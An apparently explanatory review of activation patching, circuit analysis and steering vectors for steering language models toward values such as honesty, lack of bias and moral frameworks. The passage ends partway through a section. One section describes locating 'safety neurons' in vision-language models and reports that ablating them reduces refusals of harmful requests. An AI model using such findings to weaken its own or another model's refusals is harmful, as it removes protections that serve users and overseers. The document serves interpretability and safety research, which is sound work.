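# Steering language models toward human values with circuits found by activation patching

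## Circuits, activation patching and steering vectors

Activation patching finds which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some of the model's activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs.

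Several research groups have tried to use such findings to control models. If a few components determine whether a model answers truthfully, altering them while the model runs might make it more truthful without retraining. A simpler method adds a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state and doesn't require finding those components. Researchers have tried both methods for goals such as making models more honest or less biased. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect and change, and from short or multiple-choice answers.

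### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is just a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, a model of about 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 1,600 entries. It then passes through 48 layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: at any depth it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and leaving aside a normalization step the update is

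$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

where $x^{l}$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$. Everything else here depends on those plus signs. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out one component's term, or put a different one in its place, and let the rest of the model carry on from there.

The attention block consists of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and no other kind of component moves information between tokens. A head calculates separately how much weight each earlier token gets and what to copy from it. GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version, has 144 heads, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200.

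The MLP block processes each token separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. A neuron's activation is a number that depends on how well the stream matches some pattern, and it sets how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds back to the stream. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to turn off a behaviour by silencing neurons.

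After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. An activation here means the vector of numbers that a component outputs at one token of one input.

A circuit is a small set of connected components that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a minimal hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". It requires both an attention head in the first layer, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer, which responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize".

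Real circuits are messier. The best-known one, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, the name movers, act at the last token and copy the name they attend to. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name across 500 such sentences. The circuit also contains "negative" name movers, which make the correct name less likely.

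To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it, which means setting those components' outputs to zero or to an average, and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the circuit is called faithful. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a faithful circuit is not necessarily the smallest set of components that would pass the test.

### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda describe the procedure as three runs of the model, here on a question of geography:

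1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations of the components under study. The answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output. Now the answer is "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run. Let the later layers compute as usual.

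If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome" in the third run, the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the swap for every head or layer shows which ones carry that information.

The choice of prompts determines which components activation patching can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching a prompt about the Colosseum with activations from its Italian translation finds the components that track the language of the text. Patching it with activations from "The Louvre is in" finds those that deal with the landmark. Features that both prompts share, such as being a factual statement about a place, stay the same after the swap, so patching doesn't detect the components that handle them. Ablation lacks this selectivity because zeroing a component removes everything it carries.

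Activation patching can copy activations in either direction. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the clean activation it replaces. The two tests can give different results, which is one of several ways patching can pick out the wrong components.

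To put a number on the effect, researchers usually take the logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. They then scale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean run completely:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose a model faces a true-or-false question whose right answer is "true". In one run the instructions tell it to answer honestly, and the logit difference between "true" and "false" is +3. In the other run they tell it to lie, and the difference is −2. A researcher copies one head's activation from the honest run into the lying run, and the difference rises to +1. The patch has moved the output by 3 out of a possible 5:

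$$\frac{1-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so exponentiating these figures gives the ratios. In the honest run, "true" is about 20 times as probable as "false". In the lying run, "false" is about 7 times as probable as "true". After the patch, "true" is again more probable, by a factor of about 2.7.

The model's preferred answer changes when the logit difference crosses zero, which here takes a recovery of 40%. If the lying run had started at −6, the same 60% recovery would have left the difference at −0.6, and the model would still have lied. A study that reports a high recovery score has therefore not shown that the answer changed, or vice versa. Scores can also fall below 0, when the patch pushes the model further toward the lie, or rise above 1. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of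 the right answer, partly because probability can miss components that work against that answer.

An ordinary patch changes the input of every later component that uses the patched activation. Path patching sends the new activation to one chosen target, while every other component still receives the old one. This lets a researcher tell whether head A affects the output directly or only through head B, which ordinary patching can't distinguish. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) treats the method as a formal language for localization, meaning any claim that names the components responsible for a behaviour.

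Attribution patching trades accuracy for speed. Patching each head of GPT-2 XL takes 1,200 runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching instead estimates every component's effect from the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as an activation changes:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial LD}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes provide the activations, and one backward pass provides all the gradients. The estimate is a linear approximation over the whole distance between the two activations, so it can be inaccurate because the model is nonlinear. Careful researchers therefore use these scores to shortlist components, then patch those components to measure their actual effects.

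### Gender bias in GPT-2

The method came into language-model research from medical statistics and was first used to study a social bias. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a standard problem about drugs. A drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The problem is to work out how much of the outcome is due to the drug itself and how much to the aspirin. They proposed treating a neuron or an attention head as a mediator, like the aspirin in this example.

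Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13. To measure how much of this change passes through a given neuron, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". This is activation patching, though they did not use that term, and they called the result the natural indirect effect. They repeated this for 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

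To study attention heads, they used longer sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The intervention replaced the heads' attention weights with the ones produced when the pronoun is "he".

The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads selected came from layers 4 and 5. Patching 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings and the first layer. A copy of the model with random weights showed no comparable pattern among its heads, so the concentration came from training.

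Ten well-chosen heads can match the effect of patching all 144 even though the other 134 also have an effect, because many of those reduce the total when patched. The main attention results also come from filtered data. For GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues kept 87 of 160 sentences, dropping those where the total effect was negative or weak, so the ten-head result describes sentences on which the model clearly shows the bias.

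Neurons were also hard to judge individually. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching them one at a time summed to 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. For attention heads, the sum was within about 11% of the combined effect in every version of GPT-2. If that holds for other behaviours, ranking individual heads is more useful than ranking individual neurons.

The paper diagnosed bias in GPT-2 but did not reduce it. Its closing discussion suggested that mediation analysis could show where and how to intervene to reduce bias, and later research has more or less taken this approach.

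### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to activations while the model runs, in order to shift its behaviour. The usual recipe is the difference-in-means. Collect a set of inputs $D^{+}$ that show some trait, such as truthful answers, and a set $D^{-}$ that lack it. Record the residual stream at a chosen layer for every input, average within each set, and subtract:

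$$v = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{i \in D^{+}} x_i - \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{j \in D^{-}} x_j, \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the trait. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues) builds its vectors this way from pairs of positive and negative examples, then adds them at every token after the user's prompt.

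If a steering vector is the activation of one input with the trait minus the activation of one input without it, adding the vector to the input without the trait at $\alpha = 1$ gives exactly the activation of the input with the trait. For that pair, steering and patching are the same. They differ when the vector is an average and the input is new. Patching replaces the input's activation with one from a particular donor run, which also carries information about the rest of that run's input, while steering keeps the existing activation and adds the same vector to it on every input.

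Suppose an activation is a single number that averages 4 on honest examples and 1 on dishonest ones, so the steering vector is 3. If a new input has an activation of 2, steering moves it to 5 with $\alpha = 1$ and to 11 with $\alpha = 3$, a value the model may never reach unaided. A patch can only set the activation to a value that an actual run produced, but it needs a matching donor run for each new input, while a steering vector can be computed once and reused.

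In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Earlier researchers had run gradient descent to find each vector. Turner and colleagues instead ran the model on both prompts, subtracted one residual stream from the other at one layer, and multiplied the difference by a coefficient. They then added the result at the same layer while the model processed the user's text. With this vector added, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

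In their clearest measurement, they added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2 XL and counted how often the continuation contained wedding-related words. More than 90% of continuations did when the vector was added at the best layer, against about 2% without it. The effect was present from the first layer, peaked at layer 6 and then declined. They found the best layer by trying every layer, so the method did not need a wedding circuit, which no one had located.

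Results on toxicity were weaker. One version of the paper claimed state-of-the-art results on reducing toxicity and on turning negative reviews positive, but a later version withdrew both claims after comparison with stronger methods. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the vector cut toxicity by about 20%, while the best competing method cut it by 29% and produced more fluent text. This kind of steering takes little compute and has a clear effect, but an average reader of the wedding result would probably expect it to work better on harder targets than it does.

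### What counts as a value

These methods target a value only indirectly, through the researcher's choice of examples that do and do not show the value and of a way to score the output. Those two choices define what the experiment is about. Experiments on honesty have usually tested whether a model chooses the true option, or answers correctly despite an instruction to lie. Experiments on refusal of harm usually measure the share of dangerous requests that a model declines. Vig and colleagues defined lack of bias as a ratio of 1 between the probabilities of two pronouns.

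That last measure is only a partial stand-in, because a model could reach a perfect ratio of "he" to "she" and still almost never use singular "they". In the smallest GPT-2 that Vig and colleagues tested, the probability of "they" after "The X said that" ranged from 0.2% to 4.2%, depending on the profession X. They noticed this problem and tested for it separately, a check that few stand-ins have.

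Other experiments take their list of values from psychology, most often from the theory of basic human values that the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992. It names ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle in that order. Neighbouring values share a motivation (achievement and power both concern one's own standing), while values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as power does with universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and nature. Researchers can check a steering vector against this circle. If a vector for power also raises universalism, then either the model does not organize values as people do or the vector encodes something other than power.

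Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed, instead sorts moral judgments by the concern behind them, which in the original version was care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Both theories come with questionnaires for people, and a researcher can put the same questions to a model. The questionnaires do not measure whether the model would act on a value in a long conversation or while carrying out a task.

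### Locating and then intervening

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers and organises the field around two steps, finding the components that cause a behaviour and then intervening on them to change it.

Activation patching is among the stronger tools for locating relevant components, but also among the more compute-intensive. A common substitute that takes less compute is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so patching gives stronger evidence than probing that a component is a cause.

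To intervene, a researcher can ablate a component, scale its output, fine-tune only its weights, or add a steering vector at that point. Patching can also be the intervention itself. The survey describes an experiment in which Ahsan and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with a male one. The pronouns in the case description changed, and the model's answer to whether the patient was at risk of depression changed from yes to no.

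These interventions depend on the locating step to different degrees. Fine-tuning a chosen subset of weights depends on it heavily. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the subset misses the real mechanism, training may fall short of its target or move the behaviour into other components. Silencing heads also depends on having found the right ones. Adding a vector to the residual stream depends much less on the locating step, because every later layer takes that stream as input and the vector can act through components that no one has identified.

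A steering vector that makes a model more honest is poor evidence that researchers have found the honesty circuit, even if they used the proposed circuit to choose where to add the vector. A random-component control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components, is a better test. If steering works as well with those components as with the ones selected by patching, then finding the circuit did not improve the steering.

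## What patching shows and how it can pick the wrong components

When researchers say they have found the components responsible for a behaviour, they may mean any of five things. Each has its own test, so a circuit can be correct in one sense and wrong in another.

| The components are | Test |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | Ablate everything else. The behaviour should survive. |
| Necessary | Ablate the components. The behaviour should disappear. |
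| Specific | Ablate the components on unrelated tasks. Performance there should not change. |
| Complete | Ablate the components, then search the damaged model for others that still support the behaviour. There should be none. |
| Unique | Search for a different set that passes the same tests. There should be none. |

A set of components often passes one of these tests and fails another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that four small models use for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections broke the behaviour in every model, pushing faithfulness below 0.1. But 20 connections were usually too few to produce the behaviour, and the circuits that sufficed were often large.

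A random-component control doesn't test whether components are specific to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from whole components consist largely of the same MLP blocks, whatever the task. Ablating this common set still lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size. So the control can show that some heads matter to the model without showing that they matter to honesty in particular. Circuits built from single neurons did differ between tasks, but they also differed between examples of the same task.

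A related check runs only the connections outside the circuit, called the complement. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt, found that the complements did about as badly as random circuits. This supports the claim that the circuits were necessary. But some of the circuits also did badly on their own, and when a circuit and its complement both fail, the result shows only that neither can do the task alone.

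### Two redundant heads

Suppose that heads A and B output $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and that the model's output is $\min(1, a+b)$. The model's output is then 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and either head alone is enough to make it 1.

Corrupting head A in the clean run gives $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, so the output doesn't change. Restoring head A in the corrupted run gives $\min(1, 1+0) = 1$, which fully recovers the clean output. The same holds for head B. A researcher who only corrupts heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters, and one who only restores them will conclude that each produces the clean output by itself.

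Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list four ways to test a circuit by patching. Applied to the claim that head A is the whole circuit, they give:

| Starting run | Change | Output if the claim is true | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt A | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Restore A | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | Corrupt everything except A | 1 | 1 |
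| Corrupted | Restore everything except A | 0 | 1 |

Head A passes the two sufficiency tests but fails the other two. Heads A and B together pass all four. Researchers who run only the sufficiency tests could identify just one of the heads and not realize they had missed the other.

If the output is instead $\max(0, a+b-1)$, the model needs both heads, and the results reverse. Corrupting either head removes the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

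Attribution patching does not help with redundant heads. In the clean run $a+b$ is 2, past the point where the output stops rising, so the gradient is zero and both heads score 0. If the researcher takes the gradient in the corrupted run instead, each head scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the heads' true combined effect.

Someone who makes this error can still turn the behaviour on through head A, but silencing head A to turn it off will have no effect.

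### Prompts, metrics and ablations

The way a researcher corrupts the prompt also changes which components stand out. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a similar one, as in the landmark example, with adding random noise to the key word's vectors. They restored MLP layers five at a time in GPT-2 XL, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with an earlier claim that models recall facts in their early-middle MLP layers. With swapped words, that peak was barely visible. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

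Adding noise seems to break the mechanism as well as remove the information. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, noise reduced the name movers' attention to that name from 0.58 to 0.26, close to the 0.21 on the wrong name. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that direct the name movers' attention away from the wrong name. This recovered the full logit difference when they had swapped names, but only about half of it when they had added noise.

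The results also depended on which words were corrupted. With the second "John" in the sentence changed, patching detected at most one of the three name movers by either logit difference or probability. With the first "John" and "Mary" changed instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Name movers copy the answer to the output, so missing them is a serious failure.

One objection to probability as a patching metric is that it can miss heads that work against the correct answer. In the swapped prompt, GPT-2 small gives the original answer a probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, which did not reach the detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean. Logit difference detected both heads. A study of honesty could have the same problem. If the corrupted run almost never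 produces the true answer, patching a head that works against honesty can barely lower that answer's probability.

Researchers face more choices when they test a finished circuit. Miller and colleagues counted six, including the size of the units, the token positions and the value that replaces an ablated activation. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same choices. The replacement value matters because resampling, which substitutes the activation's value from another prompt, keeps what the two prompts have in common, while zeroing the activation removes that too. A circuit's faithfulness score therefore depends partly on how it was tested.

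In one recent study, the choice of replacement values changed the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected twelve neurons for each question. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right option by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. The effect also appeared on rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly constant, typically within 0.12 of their average, while their typical size was 2.5. So the answer depended on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about particular capitals, such as Paris or Stockholm. A study that zeroes "honesty neurons" and compares them only with random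 ones could easily mistake neurons with nearly constant activations for neurons that carry information about honesty.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because later parts of the model compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. For every layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, it should have been at least as large, since ablation removes the direct effect and can also disrupt later layers.

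In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

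Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. By their measure, if a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount repaired varied a great deal from token to token, even for one head, and sometimes ablation raised the logit.

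Backup components don't account for all of the recovery after a head is removed. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of it to the normalization step before the output. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream's vector, and because normalization divides by a quantity proportional to that length, every remaining contribution grows. The ablation score then looks the same as if another head had compensated for the removed one, even though none has.

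### Patching a single direction

A component usually carries several features at once, so researchers often patch a single direction within it. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

$$x_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $x_B$ is the activation in the run under test, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the amounts of $\mathbf{v}$ in the donor run and in that run. Everything perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ stays as it was.

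Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output along a path the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$x \;\to\; (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x) \;\to\; y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only $h_3$ carries information from the input to the output. If we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden units go from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, although the patch never changed $h_3$. Because the patched direction includes both $h_1$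 and $h_2$, the difference in $h_1$ between the runs changes $h_2$, which then changes the output.

They found something similar in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the name task. They scored each patch by the share of the logit difference between the two names that it removed, so a score of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name. Patching the whole MLP activation scored −8%, which means it slightly increased the preference for the right name. Patching a single direction within the same activation, found by optimization, scored 46.7%. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output lowered the score to 13.5%. The same change to a direction in the residual stream lowered its score only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

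Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the removal test to $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify $h_3$ as an illusion too, even though it is the correct unit.

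This objection depends on a scaling choice. The vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter than 1, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1. Rescaling it to that length changes the hidden units to $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but this result weakens it. The misleading direction also passes once its remainder is rescaled, so this network is too small for the test to distinguish good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues also note that the network's labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden units would exchange their roles.

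Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The direction that scored 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they took this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure in the original paper, arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component that consistently moves the logit difference halfway still matters.

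The two groups largely agree on the facts about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and could control the answer 70% of the time from the residual stream but only 4% of the time from the MLP, so they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call the effect. This matters for steering because an optimized intervention can push the output in the desired direction through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so it might work even at randomly chosen heads.

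### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect set of tests may leave more than one candidate circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 536 different ways without contradicting the activations.

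As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. That gives some hope for language models, which learn many things, but it isn't evidence about them.

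*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness in a way that works for language models. A model shows it on a task if two circuits both perform nearly as well as the full model but share only a small fraction of their connections. The redundant heads A and B are the extreme case, with no overlap.

Yavuz looked for this kind of redundancy in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions took two steps, such as going from The Lion King to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. In each case, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and patched in their activations from the first-step question, whose answer in this example is Simba. The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching twelve random neurons never had this effect.

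Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Changing the answer from Scar to Simba took four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model had been unsure, occurring in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4 and 4 of the 13 above it. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is only suggestive. The count of alternatives is also a minimum, because it excludes neurons outside the chosen twelve.

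Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But a claim to know how the model does something is harder to defend if another explanation fits equally well.

### Where a behaviour starts and where it passes through

An attention head can cause a behaviour without being its source. Suppose fine-tuning makes some early neurons mark an instruction, and a head in the middle of the network only collects and passes on their signals. Copying that head's output into another run will transfer the behaviour, so activation patching will rank the head highly.

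Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, separate the two roles by comparing a base model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They give both models the same input. In one experiment they copy a component's activation from the tuned model into the base model, and this brings along whatever the tuned model's earlier layers contributed. In the other they copy only the component's weights, so it has to work with the base model's own signals. The score for copying weights is

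$$E_w(c) = \text{average of } \frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s tuned weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

Here $F$ measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer aligns with a difference-in-means direction for following instructions. A score of 1 means that one component's weights account for the whole difference between the models.

A component that scores high for its activation and low for its weights is probably passing on a signal from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found the likely sources in early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal, and later components turned it into a response. A low weight score is weaker evidence than a high one because they computed the scores by replacing one component at a time. A component whose new weights only work in combination with other new weights would score low and seem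 only to pass on a signal.

If patching has identified a head that only relays information, training that head alone may leave the source of the behaviour unchanged, though a steering vector applied there could still work.

### A careful search for safety neurons

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, designed a search that guards against several of these errors. They studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and looked for neurons that make a model refuse harmful requests. The search has five steps:

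1. Screen the neurons with a probe. The probe learns to tell harmful requests that the model refused from safe requests that it answered. Labelling requests by content alone could have picked out neurons that respond to weapons, say, rather than neurons involved in refusing. This reduced about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates per model.
2. Patch the candidates one at a time. On 250 harmful requests, replace the neuron's activation with its average over safe requests, and measure how much less likely the model becomes to open with a refusal phrase.
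3. Apply the same patch to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, to see how much the score moves when an arbitrary neuron changes.
4. Correct for multiple tests. A 5% threshold would let through about 100 of 2,000 neurons that had no effect. Li and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which instead keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the confirmed neurons to 5%.
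5. Hold the confirmed neurons at their safe average and repeat the whole search, with new probes and a new comparison against controls, for three rounds in all.

The repetition was essential because the first round found only 38% to 78% of each model's eventual total, which ranged from 48 to 130 neurons across the ten models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Ablating the full set lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same datasets and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different dataset.

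This is good evidence of necessity and some evidence of completeness. But the repeated search still can't find a pair of neurons that are as fully redundant as heads A and B. Patching either one alone changes nothing, so neither passes the first round. Since neither is then silenced, each continues to mask the other's effect in later rounds. Li and colleagues ranked the candidates and tested a fixed number of them, so the number of confirmed neurons may also depend on that limit.

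They also compared a judge model's verdicts with a count of stock phrases to check whether the neurons control the decision to refuse or only the usual wording of a refusal. The answer varied by model, and in some models ablation had mostly removed the stock phrases rather than the refusals.

The same search on harmful images, each paired with a neutral request, confirmed between zero and nine neurons per model. Ablating them lowered refusals by up to 40 points on images like those used in the search. On a different set of images, ablation changed refusals by less than 4 points in seven of the eight models with confirmed neurons. Neurons can evidently pass the controls and the statistical correction and still have an effect specific to one dataset.

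### Three claims a steering study can make

The most modest claim is that the intervention changed the model's behaviour. Researchers can check this by comparing outputs on new prompts with and without the intervention, even if they haven't found the correct circuit. Li and colleagues' finding that refusals fell would hold even if their neurons only relayed signals from elsewhere in the model, or were one of several sets that could produce the same effect.

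A stronger claim is that only the intended behaviour changed. This claim is also about outputs, but it is much harder to test fully because researchers can check only for side effects they think of. In the same ten models, ablating the text safety neurons changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 7.4%. Scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models that completed it. A correct circuit would help researchers decide what else to test by showing which other behaviours use the same components.

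The strongest claim researchers can make is that they understand the mechanism, which requires them to have found the right circuit. Successful steering doesn't show that they have, because a patch can act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, or remove a constant signal that the model needs for every question. To support the claim, researchers need to patch in both directions, run a control that substitutes activations from similar prompts, and search seriously for rival circuits. If a rival passes the same tests, they know that either circuit can produce the behaviour, but not which components the model normally uses.

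## Steering toward named human values with vectors and neurons

Some researchers try to strengthen a named value, such as security or benevolence, instead of changing one behaviour at a time. Few of them first look for a circuit with activation patching. Most choose where to intervene by trying every layer, training a probe, or counting how often neurons fire. Their behavioural results therefore don't depend on finding the right circuit, though their claims about where a model encodes a value may.

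### Changing the argument but not the decision

Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, tried to steer Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model with 18 layers, toward either Kantian ethics, which judges an act by duty, or utilitarianism, which judges it by its consequences. The test was a dilemma about whether to report a criminal parent.

Tlaie's method, SARA (Similarity-based Activation Steering with Repulsion and Attraction), uses three prompts: the dilemma, an attracting prompt to steer toward and a repelling prompt to steer away from. For Kantian steering, the attracting prompt states that only moral duties matter and the repelling prompt states that only consequences do. Utilitarian steering swaps these two prompts.

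1. Run the model on all three prompts and record the activations at one layer. Each prompt gives a table with a row for every neuron and a column for every token.
2. Reduce the three tables to the same width, since the prompts differ in length. SARA does this with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table as a ranked list of patterns, and keeps as many patterns as the shortest prompt has tokens.
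3. Adjust the dilemma's activations to be more similar to the attracting prompt's and less similar to the repelling prompt's. The adjustment depends on how similar they already were, whereas Turner and colleagues' method adds the same vector regardless.

Tlaie applied SARA at every layer in turn, with five samples each time. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus then sorted the answers into eight ethical schools. Utilitarian steering produced more utilitarian answers, and Kantian steering produced more duty-based ones. Steering worked best at early and late layers and gave mixed results at middle layers. In the results section, Tlaie charts the shift but doesn't give a number for it.

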